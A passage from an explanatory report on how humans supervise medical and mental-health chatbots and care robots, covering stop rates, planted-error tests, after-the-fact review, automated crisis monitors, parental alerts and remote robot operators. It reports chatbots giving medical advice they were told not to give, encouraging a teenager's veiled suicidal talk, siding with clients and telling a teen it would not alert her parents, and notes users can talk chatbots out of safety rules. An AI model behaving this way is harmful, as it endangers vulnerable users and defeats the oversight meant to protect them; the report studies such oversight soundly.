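(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 3 percent, at a one-sided 95 percent confidence level. At 3 percent, supervisors would have stopped about 43 conversations if all 1,452 urgent care visits in the study period had begun with AMIE. The researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one after 50 conversations because replies had become slow. For either version alone, the upper bound on the rate is nearly 6 percent.

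Smaller trials establish even less. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) reports no inappropriate chatbot interactions among 19 students who used a chatbot between group therapy sessions. By the same calculation, up to 15 percent of such students could run into one. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop. Google has begun a nationwide randomised study with the company Included Health, announced in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026). A large enough trial could narrow the range considerably.

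However, all of these AMIE figures measure stops, and a supervisor can only stop what she notices. Let *d* be the share of conversations that take a dangerous turn and *c* the share of those that the supervisor catches. The rate of stops is *d* × *c*, and the Boston result shows only that this product is at most about 3 percent. The share of conversations that take a dangerous turn could then be as high as 3 percent if supervisors catch all of them, 6 percent if they catch half, and 30 percent if they catch one in ten. Even a complete absence of stops could mean either that the chatbot was safe or that the physicians had stopped paying attention to a much less safe one.

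Some evidence supports the happier explanation. Three physicians who had not supervised the conversation rated each one afterwards. By their median rating, the medical history was inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. The supervisor who noticed the wrong date was evidently reading. But the raters were judging how well AMIE interviewed patients and did not have to say whether a supervisor should have stepped in. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that AMIE was "conversationally safe". That is plausible for the patients they admitted to the study, but they did not measure how much of the safety came from the supervisors, or how much the supervisors would have added if AMIE had gone wrong.

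### Planting errors to find out what supervisors miss

The direct way to measure *c* is to stage errors. An actor or a second language model plays the patient, so no real patient receives the bad advice. The testers script an error at a set point in the session, such as the chatbot telling a patient with crushing chest pain to wait for Thursday's appointment. The supervisor gets this session during an ordinary shift without knowing it is a test. The testers record whether she intervenes, how long she takes and what she tells the patient.

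Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a chatbot that suggests a drug without asking about allergies, because these are easier to miss. The test also needs sessions with nothing wrong in them, to identify supervisors who catch the planted errors only because they stop too many conversations.

Developers already test chatbots with invented patients, who could also be used to test the physicians. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulated patients built to test Mo, a medical chatbot run by the French health insurer Alan. A language model plays each patient from a card that sets out the patient's medical history, underlying condition and behaviour. The researchers could therefore include far more emergencies and rare conditions than a real service would see in a few weeks. *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues,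 2025) reports that testers played 42 invented people before a trial of the mental health chatbot Woebot.

Such a test can be fairly small because the testers do not have to wait for errors to happen. A team that catches 20 out of 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14 percent of errors of that kind. If the team catches 59 out of 59, that upper limit falls below 5 percent. Divided among seven supervisors, 59 planted errors come to eight or nine tests each.

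Tests that use planted errors are hard to keep realistic. If the errors are frequent, supervisors will expect them and watch more closely than they would on a normal day, but if they are rare, the results take months to collect. One reasonable compromise is to tell supervisors that tests will happen but not when, and to keep running them for as long as the service operates. Knowing that any session might be a test may also help supervisors stay attentive.

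### Reading messages after they have been sent

Live supervision takes a lot of staff time. AMIE needed a physician to watch every chat from start to finish, and another clinician still saw the patient afterwards. Other teams have saved some of that effort by letting the supervisor read each reply after the recipient does.

At Alan, a general practitioner had to rate every message from Mo within 15 minutes by choosing one of four icons. The lowest rating hid the message from the patient and required the doctor to take over. Doctors could also stop Mo at any moment, after which it stayed off, or contact the patient directly in urgent cases. After the chat, they had to check in with the patient themselves. Mo did not handle psychological emergencies.

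Over three weeks in autumn 2024, patients completed 298 conversations with Mo, and the doctors reviewed 1,265 of its messages. They rated 45 as poor and hid three, and Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages did no harm. The doctors found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation, but rated no conversation dangerous overall. Unlike silent watching, compulsory ratings leave a record that somebody responded to each message, and the 45 poor ratings suggest that the doctors were not tapping "good" every time. A tired doctor could still do that, so planted errors would be useful here too.

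A chat with Mo could end well before the first rating was due under the 15-minute limit. Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and the patient in 1.1, so one exchange took about 1.3 minutes. With a little over four messages from Mo per conversation, a chat could be finished in under six minutes. Doctors may often have been quicker than the rule required, but Lizée and colleagues give only the limit. The rule by itself guarantees that a doctor will see bad advice soon after the patient does, but not necessarily while the patient is still chatting.

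The delay was longer in the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. The trial gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders access to the chatbot on their phones, while 104 others waited. Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a National Elf Service commentary on the trial. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies, such as those giving medical advice. The same counts appear in *randomized trial of a generative ai chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary by C4TBH, a Dartmouth research centre.

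Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. There was only about one intervention for every 900 messages, but that still meant 28 interventions in a group of 106 people. AMIE's record of no stops comes from single conversations with patients whose complaints were not about mental health, so it can't be expected to hold for a group like this one.

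In Pushkin's podcast interview *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), senior researcher Nicholas Jacobson says he read every message to and from Therabot during the first half of the trial, usually within about an hour, and got little sleep. The main surprise was that a number of users described medical symptoms, including those of sexually transmitted infections, and Therabot advised them on treatment when it should have referred them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but the team contacted all of these users and recommended that they see a physician.

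An hour's delay did not matter much in those cases, because such an infection can usually wait that long, but somebody about to take an overdose needs help sooner. Use of Therabot also rose in the middle of the night, when a human reader is most likely to be asleep. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the team must be equipped to intervene "possibly right away". Reading every message within an hour is too slow for that. The team also had software that paged them when it detected a possible crisis, Jacobson tells Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*.

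Woebot's researchers waited longest to review their chatbot's output, reading its 2,207 generated replies only after the two-week trial ended. During the trial, software screened what users and the chatbot wrote, and the researchers monitored adverse events. None of the replies broke the rules they had set, but four were undesirable. In one, Woebot told a user who felt hungover that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories", and the review came too late to do anything for that user. But two people examined every reply, which gives a more dependable count of errors than one person watching live. A trial could do both, with a live supervisor to protect patients and a full review afterwards to count the errors she missed.

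| System | When a person reads the reply | What they can still prevent | What they are too late for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | As it appears | The patient acting on it, and further bad replies | The patient seeing it |
| Mo | Within 15 minutes | Harm that takes hours, such as a wrong dose planned for the evening | Anything the patient does at once, and often the rest of the chat |
| Therabot | Usually within about an hour, in the first half of the trial | Harm that takes days, such as leaving an infection untreated | A crisis that develops in minutes, unless software alerts staff sooner |
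| Woebot | After the two-week trial | The same error with later users | Any harm to the user who received it |

Therabot's team also made the unusual choice to keep the chatbot talking when a user seems to be in danger. A member of staff calls or texts the user in the meantime, and the chat continues even if the user refuses to answer. Jacobson explains in Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that he would rather people kept something they are already willing to use, because cutting it off could make matters worse. The trial did not compare this with ending the chat, so his reasoning remains untested. It makes sense when the danger comes from the user's own state of mind and the chatbot is behaving well, but if the chatbot's replies are causing the harm, further messages add to it. Stop criteria for people in distress should therefore require a supervisor to join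 the conversation in the first case, and to switch the chatbot off and take its place in the second.

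## Automatic alerts that call in a human

Escalation means that software hands a case to a person, as Therabot's software did when it paged the team about a possible crisis. The supervisor is then on the loop but sees only the conversations the software flags, so her control depends on what it flags and how soon she responds.

### From a message to an alert

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in daily use at Grow Therapy, an American company with a network of more than 25,000 clinicians. The company offers therapy clients an AI coach to use between sessions, and clients had about 350,000 conversations with it in ten months. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

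Suppose a client writes to the coach late one evening that she is thinking of ending her life.

1. Two language models receive her message at the same time. One writes the coach's reply. The other, the safety model, checks the message in context for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency.
2. If the safety model finds nothing, the client receives the coach's reply.
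3. If it finds a lower level of concern, the system checks in with her. For example, it may ask a client who describes fights with her partner whether she feels safe at home.
4. If it finds a serious concern, as it should here, the system pauses the conversation, displays the number of the 988 crisis line and notifies her therapist.
5. The therapist can read the conversation and decides whether to restore access to the coach.

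Developers use a separate model because users can persuade a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and a chatbot that is ignoring them is unlikely to report the problem.

The last step gives the therapist authority over the coach, which stays off until she acts. She can also switch it off for any client at any time. But the notification goes to her online portal, and Scult and colleagues do not report how soon therapists open it. Until she acts, the client has a phone number but no coach, so any protection in the first minutes comes from the software.

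The safety model also checks the client's messages for signs of danger. This layer isn't designed to raise an alarm if the coach gives bad advice to a client who seems calm.

Other chatbots have weaker arrangements. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that most reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot. One chatbot blocked further use after detecting a crisis, and another switched to prewritten replies that pointed to crisis lines. The most common response was to refer the user to a helpline or the emergency services.

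### What Grow Therapy's reviewers found

Real-time monitoring is the second of three layers of protection for Grow Therapy's AI coach. The first is preventive design, in which psychologists write the coach's instructions and test the coach on simulated clients. The instructions tell it not to diagnose, give medication advice or intervene in crises. One simulated client starts by asking about anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking more than the prescribed dose of his medication. Other tests check that the system does not escalate harmless conversations.

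The third layer is continuous quality assurance. Another language model scores every conversation, and clinicians read a selection. They give priority to conversations that set off a safety alert, and read a larger share of conversations with low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

These clinicians noticed that the safety system was unnecessarily sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. The company adjusted the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report fewer needless interruptions and no loss of real detections, but give no figures for either. The clinicians also found that the coach increasingly took the client's side in quarrels with other people, a fault that an alarm looking for danger in the client's messages would not catch. The coach was carrying too much of the client's earlier account into each reply, so the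 engineers shortened its memory.

Reviewers confirmed that a conversation was of lower quality about four times as often when the scoring model had flagged it as when it had not. Flagging therefore directs clinicians to worse conversations, but the share of poor conversations it catches depends on how many it flags. With a fourfold difference, flagging 5 percent of conversations would catch only about 17 percent of the poor ones, while flagging 20 percent would catch half. Scult and colleagues do not report what share the model flagged. Their fourfold figure is also about quality in general, and they give no rate of missed crises.

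### Why most alerts are false

A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alerts. Its sensitivity is the share of real crises that set off an alert, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that do not. If 10 of a service's 10,000 conversations involve a real crisis, a monitor with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would produce about 9 correct alerts and 500 false ones.

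crises caught = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

share of alerts that are real = 9 / (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8 percent

The monitor catches nine of the ten crises, but a clinician has to open about 57 alerts for each crisis she finds. Harmless conversations outnumber crises by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alerts than the crises do. An alert is still informative, because a flagged conversation has a 1.8 percent chance of being a crisis, compared with 0.1 percent for conversations overall.

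The service can change these numbers by moving the threshold, the level of risk at which the monitor sends an alert. The figures in this table are invented but show the usual trade-off.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Crises caught, on average | Crises missed, on average | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 85% | 9.5 | 0.5 | about 1,500 | 0.6% |
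| Middle | 90% | 95% | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| High | 70% | 99% | 7 | 3 | about 100 | 6.5% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches two more crises and adds 400 false alerts, or 200 for each extra crisis. Lowering it from middle to low catches half a crisis more on average and adds 1,000 false alerts, or 2,000 for each extra crisis. If a clinician needs five minutes for each alert, finding one more person in danger takes about 17 hours of reading in the first case, which is easy to justify, and 167 in the second. At the low threshold, a clinician would also dismiss about 158 false alerts for every real one, and she might begin to dismiss real ones out of habit.

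False alerts also affect the people who set them off. If every alert pauses the conversation, the middle threshold interrupts one harmless conversation in 20, and a client who is interrupted may decide not to mention her panic attacks again. Grow Therapy's tiers reduce this problem. A check-in disrupts the conversation little, so it can have a low threshold, while a pause needs a higher one.

### Alerts in a two-week pilot

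Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested a chatbot made by their employer, Spring Health, on 125 adults with at least mild anxiety or depression. They set the automatic monitor to high sensitivity because the chatbot was new. Over two weeks, 10 participants (8 percent) set off one alert each, and a clinician reviewed every flagged transcript within two hours.

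None of the ten alerts needed a phone call. Five concerned possible self-harm, but the participants had mentioned death in connection with something else, such as a panic attack, or had said that they felt like a burden. The other five, two about harm to others and three about harm from others, turned out to involve hypothetical situations or ordinary conflicts.

Even a good monitor would often produce ten false alerts out of ten. If 1.8 percent of alerts are real, as in the example, ten alerts in a row will all be false about 83 percent of the time. Graupensperger and colleagues also excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, which made real crises even rarer. But these results come from flagged transcripts, so they do not show whether the monitor missed anyone.

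The two-hour limit was manageable because there was less than one alert a day. With 10,000 users and the same alert rate per user, clinicians would have to review 800 alerts in two weeks, or about 57 a day, including nights and weekends. Even a service that always meets the limit needs an automatic response to cover the time before a clinician reads the alert.

### How accurate real monitors are

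Olisaeloka and colleagues found that the accuracy of developers' crisis detectors was largely unexamined or unreported. An exception is ASTRA, a monitor built at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago that analyzes whole conversations between a user and a therapy chatbot. To test it, three clinicians wrote 100 invented conversations with obvious, subtle or no signs of risk, and human raters then decided which risks were present (*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026).

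ASTRA flagged every conversation in which the user had thoughts of self-harm, and raised no false alarms for this risk. But the test covered only 100 conversations, so the 95 percent confidence interval for specificity runs from 95 to 100 percent. In a service with 10,000 conversations, that range means anywhere from zero to 500 false alerts, so the service can't use this result to estimate how many clinicians it will need.

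ASTRA was worse at detecting the chatbot's mistakes. It caught 74 percent of conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to thoughts of self-harm, and 68 percent of those in which the chatbot was rude or otherwise inappropriate. Szoke and colleagues have not yet tested ASTRA on real clients, who may express themselves in ways the three clinicians did not think of.

Automatic alerts could miss teenagers' euphemisms for suicide. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots. All ten responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide. But when a depressed 15-year-old girl said she wanted to "cross over" and join her AI friends in eternity, three encouraged her. Clark tested chatbots, not monitors, but a monitor built on a similar language model could make the same mistake.

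### Alerts to parents

A teenager who uses ChatGPT or Meta AI has no therapist connected to the account, so OpenAI and Meta send alerts to parents instead. OpenAI announced its alerts in *Introducing parental controls* (September 2025). Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case, and OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The company said it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent.

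In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Parents still receive alerts only if their account is linked to the teenager's. OpenAI's current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, lists three main reasons for an alert: reviewers find a serious self-harm concern, they find signs of disordered eating, or OpenAI permanently closes the account over conversations about violence. The company is also gradually introducing alerts for conversations it ends and accounts it suspends over violence. On the help page, OpenAI warns that all this is "not real-time monitoring".

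Meta started its own alerts in July 2026. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system looks for references to suicide or self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person reviews every flagged chat before an alert goes out. If the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta alerts the parent. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, and Meta promised them worldwide by the end of the year. It is also building a way to contact emergency services when a user of any age seems to be at imminent risk of suicide. The announcement gives no figures for review times or missed cases.

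Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested OpenAI's alerts between July and September 2026 and reported the results in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parent accounts and posed as four invented teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the first few messages. No parent account received an alert.

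If 12 accounts had been working normally and each had at least a 22 percent chance of an alert, the chance of getting no alerts would have been less than 5 percent. A 22 percent detection rate would be very poor, but OpenAI pointed out that alerts start only about three hours after the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media found that only some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that. It does not say how many, so the true upper limit on the detection rate is higher than 22 percent, and nobody can calculate it from the published results.

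The testers received four alerts on accounts they had used for weeks. Before the August launch, one came three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other came three days after. Both alerts after the launch came within an hour. All 450 prompts in the later test came from one account, and a parent needs only one early alert, so the headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the result sound worse than it is. The three-day delay and the lack of alerts on new accounts are more worrying than the low count.

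Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. That is possible, but four alerts are weak evidence. The accounts also differed in more than their history, since the new ones were free and the ones that produced alerts were paid. It is also unclear whether the software missed the conversations or the reviewers decided against an alert after it flagged them. A human check reduces false alerts but creates a second chance to miss a crisis. If the software and the reviewers each recognise 90 percent of the crises that reach them, parents hear about only 81 percent.

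According to Tech Times UK, OpenAI has committed to alerting parents in less than an hour if the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media found that some mental health apps for teenagers were faster, phoning a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

A parent who receives an alert may have little control. The alerts in the test did not say when the conversation took place, and OpenAI sent no further alerts when the crisis conversations continued. Parents never see the transcript. They can block ChatGPT during set hours, but testers got around this by changing the device's time zone. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. This ends the alerts, but OpenAI tells the parent that the accounts were unlinked. In one test, alerts were switched on, but ChatGPT told a teenager that it would not contact her parents.

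Hiding the transcript protects the teenager's privacy, which in some families also matters for safety. One of the invented teenagers was a 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father and said he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert could correctly report her suicidal thoughts and still put her in danger. A human reviewer could notice this, which is a good reason to accept some delay. But the reviewer would then need somebody else to contact, and OpenAI lets each teenager link to only one parent or guardian at a time.

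### Reading everything or only what the software flags

Grow Therapy's clinicians read only a fraction of the coach's conversations. The strongest case for this selective review is that requiring them to read everything might make clients less safe, as Scult and colleagues argue. They cite vigilance research in which motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. As a chatbot improves, its errors become rarer and the reader's attention is more likely to drift. In the example of 10,000 conversations, someone who reads everything finds a crisis once in 1,000 conversations, while someone who reads only alerts finds one in about 57 and can get to it sooner.

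Scult and colleagues also say that full review can't scale, and Olisaeloka and colleagues agree that it is unlikely to work outside small trials. That is clearly true if a clinician has to approve each reply before the client sees it, because a client who writes at two in the morning would have to wait for a clinician. It is less clear if clinicians read the conversations afterwards. At five minutes each, reading 350,000 conversations would take about 29,000 hours, or roughly 17 full-time jobs over ten months. A company with a network of 25,000 clinicians could probably arrange that, so the argument about cost is weaker than the argument about attention.

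An automatic monitor finds only the kinds of problem it was designed to detect, which is the best argument for having a person review all messages. A suicide monitor, for example, would have missed Therabot's advice on sexually transmitted infections, which the team noticed because a researcher was reading every message.

Selective review also shows clinicians false alerts every day but leaves missed crises among the unread conversations. Clinicians will therefore tend to notice when the threshold is too low, as they did with panic symptoms at Grow Therapy, but may not notice when it is too high. Random checks help only a little. In the example, the one missed crisis is among about 9,500 unflagged conversations, so a clinician who reads 500 of them at random has only about a 5 percent chance of finding it.

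For crises, three numbers would decide which approach catches more. Let *h* be the share that people catch when they read everything, *s* the monitor's sensitivity and *r* the share of flagged crises that the reviewer recognises as real. Selective review catches more if

*s* × *r* > *h*

If *s* is 90 percent and *r* is 95 percent, full review is better only if it catches more than 86 percent of crises. Grow Therapy has published none of these three numbers, and the Spring Health pilot could not measure them because it had no confirmed crises. ASTRA's results give an estimate of *s*, but only for invented conversations.

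A service could measure all three by planting scripted crises in the normal workload of two groups of clinicians, one that reads everything and one that reads only what the monitor flags. The scripts should include euphemisms and problems the monitor was not designed to find, since those are the cases where full review is most likely to do better. The service should also record how long each group takes to find each crisis.

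Planted cases still cover only what the testers thought of. Grow Therapy could add a check that most chatbot companies can't, because each client has a therapist who is likely to hear about a suicide attempt or hospital stay. The company could then check whether the client's last conversations with the coach had set off an alert.

Until somebody has done this, a new chatbot with a hundred users should have people reading every conversation, because nobody yet knows what the monitor should look for. A service with hundreds of thousands of conversations has more reason to rely on alerts, as long as it keeps inserting simulated crises to measure how many its monitor misses.

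## Remote operators who take over a care robot

A remote operator is a supervisor who moves a robot from another place, by steering it or giving it a new goal. A clinician who answers an alert about a chatbot reads the conversation and contacts the user, but someone who answers an alert about a robot may also have to move it, perhaps while it stands beside a person who needs care.

SANDRo, a European project, designed a care-centre robot around a remote operator. The robot's maker, PAL Robotics, describes it in an undated account on the website of HispaRob, a Spanish robotics network. The robot has wheels and an arm that can reach the floor. An operator in a support centre connects when someone calls or an alert goes off. She talks with the resident by voice and video, and controls the arm from a cockpit that lets her feel the forces acting on it. She can pick up a dropped object, put a mug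 in a drawer or inspect a wound through the camera on the robot's wrist. The partners were running trials in the Netherlands and planned more in Paris and Barcelona, but the account includes no results.

### Calling the operator and finding out what happened

Suppose this robot is bringing a resident a glass of water and gets stuck between her bed and a chair. The operator can't help until the robot or a person calls her, and the robot's sensors may miss the problem. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues (2021) tested a robot whose laser scanner detected obstacles at only one height, and it sometimes drove into furniture that stuck out above or below that height. A robot can't report a collision it hasn't detected, so staff and residents need their own way to call the operator, preferably one that doesn't depend on clear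 speech.

Next, an operator has to be free and the network has to work. The delay and the number of robots she covers both matter. Until she connects, the robot should wait in a safe state, meaning one in which stopping does not itself endanger the care recipient. For example, a robot holding a glass of water can usually stand still safely, but not if it is blocking the recipient's way to the toilet.

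Once connected, the operator has to work out what the robot was doing, what it is holding and where the resident is. She did not see the minutes before the alarm, so a short recording of them would help. After that she depends on the cameras, and choosing and aiming them adds to her work.

Valiton, Baez and colleagues, in *Active Telepresence Assistance for Supervisory Control*, studied remote supervision of a two-armed nursing robot that stacked cups or put them in a bin. The 14 participants were mostly engineering students, averaging about 21 years old. Before each movement, they had to say whether the robot was about to make a mistake, and each trial contained 11 to 15 planted mistakes. They also answered arithmetic questions, which measured how much attention they had left. They could look through a wide-angle camera on the robot's head or a movable one on its free hand.

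When the robot aimed the hand camera automatically, participants decided faster but did not detect errors more accurately. When it also chose which camera to show, they became less confident in their answers and trusted the automation less. Most preferred the hand camera for checking a grip, but they differed in how they followed larger movements, and some switched between cameras several times to find one error. The robot should therefore probably aim the camera and let the operator choose the view. Nurses who know what can go wrong at a bedside might look for different things than engineering students.

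### Steering every movement or choosing a goal

An operator who understands the problem still has to decide how much of the movement to control herself. She can steer every movement, choose only a destination and let the robot find its own way there, or do something in between.

Olatunji and colleagues compared these two levels on a telepresence robot, a screen and camera on wheels that lets a caregiver visit someone remotely. Twenty people recruited from Örebro University in Sweden played the caregiver. Their average age was 29, and 14 had a technical background. A humanoid robot called Pepper played the older resident of a test apartment.

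Participants steered by holding down the mouse on the video image, and the robot slowed near obstacles. They set a goal by clicking on a map or on a button for a room. In the goal condition, they could switch to steering at any time. The simple task was to find Pepper, exchange greetings and drive back to the charging station. In the complex task, participants had to check the front door, the kitchen tap and a charger, and look for objects on the floor that could cause a fall.

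| | Simple task, steering | Simple task, goal | Complex task, steering | Complex task, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed every part (of 20) | 19 | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| Own rating of performance (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Switched to steering (of 20) | n/a | 3 | n/a | 9 |
| Noticed the fall hazard in the robot's path (of 20) | n/a | n/a | 8 | 9 |

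Olatunji and colleagues conclude that people performed better when they gave the robot goals on the simple task and when they steered it on the complex one. The participants' ratings fit that conclusion, but the completion counts slightly favor the opposite pattern. The counts are also hard to interpret, because the study counted anyone who did more than half of a goal-mode task by steering as a success for steering. The experiment therefore does not settle whether goals or steering works better for each task.

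The last row matters more for care. At either level, more than half of the participants missed an object on the floor, although looking for such objects was part of the task. Some skipped the search, possibly because they assumed they had already seen most of the floor during earlier checks. A caregiver checking a frail person's home through a robot could make the same assumption, so a remote check should not be the only protection against falls.

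Participants switched to steering when the robot got stuck between obstacles, when they could not tell what it was doing, or when they were afraid it would hit something. A support centre would get calls in these same situations. An operator who sends a stuck robot another goal relies on the same navigation software that has just failed, so operators need to be able to steer even if setting goals works better most of the time. Operators who rarely steer will be out of practice when they have to.

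A robot's arms are harder to steer than its wheels because the operator has to control the position and angle of each hand. Unni Krishnan (2025), in *Perception and Action Assistance for the Remote Control of Robotic Manipulation*, describes a comparison of three ways to do this, with eight nursing students aged 19 to 21: using a gamepad, a pair of pen-like devices or their own bodies. When the operator used her body, cameras tracked her, the robot's arms copied hers, and its base moved forward when she stepped forward. She squatted to start or stop controlling the robot.

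| Control | Average practice time | Time to pick up one object after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Body movements | 219 s | 61 s |
| Gamepad | 792 s | 90 s |
| Pen-like devices | 870 s | 228 s |

The students learned to control the robot with body movements in under four minutes, but this method is physically tiring and less precise. It seems suitable for a nurse who takes over for a few minutes, but not for somebody who does it all day. The students moved objects on a counter, so the times don't show how safely they could have touched a patient.

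The visual information an operator needs also depends on the level of control. In another of Unni Krishnan's experiments, 18 people chose graphics to overlay on the camera image. For steering, 13 wanted information about the robot's immediate surroundings. When they shared control with the software, 12 preferred guidance about the whole route. When the robot did nearly everything, they tended to prefer no markings for obstacles or targets. A single fixed display would therefore poorly suit an operator who switches between levels.

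### Giving control back

In the Örebro test, clicking on the video image cancelled the robot's current goal. The robot stopped when the participant released the mouse and stayed still until it got a new command. If an operator used such a system to free the robot carrying the water and then disconnected, the robot would stay where it was, still holding the glass.

Of the 12 participants who switched to steering, six went back to setting goals once they had solved the problem. The other six kept switching until they finished the task. With every switch, an operator can lose track of whether she or the software is in control. In Unni Krishnan's experiment, people who chose conspicuous notices showing when the software was helping had about 25 percent less mental workload in shared control than people who chose other displays. Participants chose their own displays, so other differences between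 the groups may explain part of the gap.

The resident also needs to know that the operator is handing control back to the robot. Before disconnecting, the operator can tell the resident what the robot will do next, set its new goal and watch its first few movements. The operator should also ask somebody to move the chair, or the robot will soon get stuck again.

### Who the operators are

Hannover Messe's *Care staff control humanoid telerobots for the first time* (2025) describes Teleskoop, a three-year project in which care staff controlled a humanoid robot in private homes in Germany. The robot maker Devanthro, the research centre FZI and geriatric researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin ran the project, and three outpatient care providers took part. Operators used virtual-reality equipment to see the home through the robot, called Robody, which accompanied people in everyday situations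 for a total of 23 days. The partners found that a human operator was essential to acceptance. That is encouraging, but 23 days is a short time to live with such a robot, and the announcement does not include the number of participants or how often they refused a visit.

NEO, a humanoid made by 1X, is a household product and not a care device, but older people may well have one at home. In October 2026 it was on sale for $20,000 and worked under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. Fortune (2025) reported that the operators are 1X employees who can use the robot's body and cameras. A Wall Street Journal reporter had tried NEO by then, and it did none of the test tasks autonomously. The Jerusalem Post reported that Bernt Børnich,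 the head of 1X, admitted that operators would do most of the work at first. OODA Loop noted that by the summer of 2026 the company was planning deliveries by December but had still not specified which jobs NEO would do without help.

1X calls the arrangement "Scheduled Expert Mode" on its product page, *NEO*. Owners choose in an app when an operator may take over and for which tasks. They can set no-go zones and have the software blur people in the image. Børnich wants NEO to work without operators one day but acknowledges that this may take a lot of data from early users who agree to share it, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

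Scheduled remote operation works well for laundry but is much less useful if the robot gets stuck in a doorway at three in the morning, when a support centre like SANDRo's would have to respond. Anyone who buys a robot for a frail relative should therefore ask whether operators respond to alarms or work only at scheduled times.

These privacy settings also give control to the buyer, who may not be the person on camera. A son who buys a robot for his mother may have the app on his own phone, and could decide when a stranger sees her in her nightdress. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X would ask people who pre-ordered to let operators look into their homes, partly to collect training data. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more data its owner shares.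 Refusing to share data is harder for someone who needs help to get a meal than for someone who wants a tidier kitchen, so consent to being helped should be separate from consent to training.

### What older people wanted from the person behind the screen

The best account of how recipients experience a remote operator comes from a study of a tablet app. *Negotiating Relation Work with Telehealth Home Care Companionship Technologies* (Lazar, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) followed ten women aged 68 to 89 in independent-living communities in the north-west of the United States. The women had an app, which the researchers call PetTalk, that showed a cartoon dog or cat. Operators in Asia watched and listened through the tablet and typed replies, which a synthetic voice with an American accent read out. The operators were available day and night. They chatted with the women and reminded them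 to eat, drink and take their medication.

The researchers told the women at the start that humans were operating PetTalk, although its cartoon and artificial voice meant it could have worked as a Wizard of Oz system. The women soon became more interested in the operators than in the pet. One objected when an operator, speaking as the cat, said it had been dreaming about chasing rabbits: "I'm a grown woman; I'm not a little child." The women worked out that several operators were taking turns using the same voice, and told some of them apart by their humour. At the end, one woman wanted to say goodbye to each operator.

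They also disliked how one-sided the conversations were. Operators asked personal questions but could not answer such questions themselves, and they kept notes that relatives could read. Sometimes the reminders got in the way of listening. When one woman said she couldn't hear over her fan, the operator answered "Awesome" and asked about her medication.

Eight women finished the three months. Most did not want to continue, although many said they would miss the PetTalk device. One woman who left early called it a threat because the operators were in her "precious, private apartment". Another participant came home tired, and when PetTalk started a conversation, she felt she had to be gracious.

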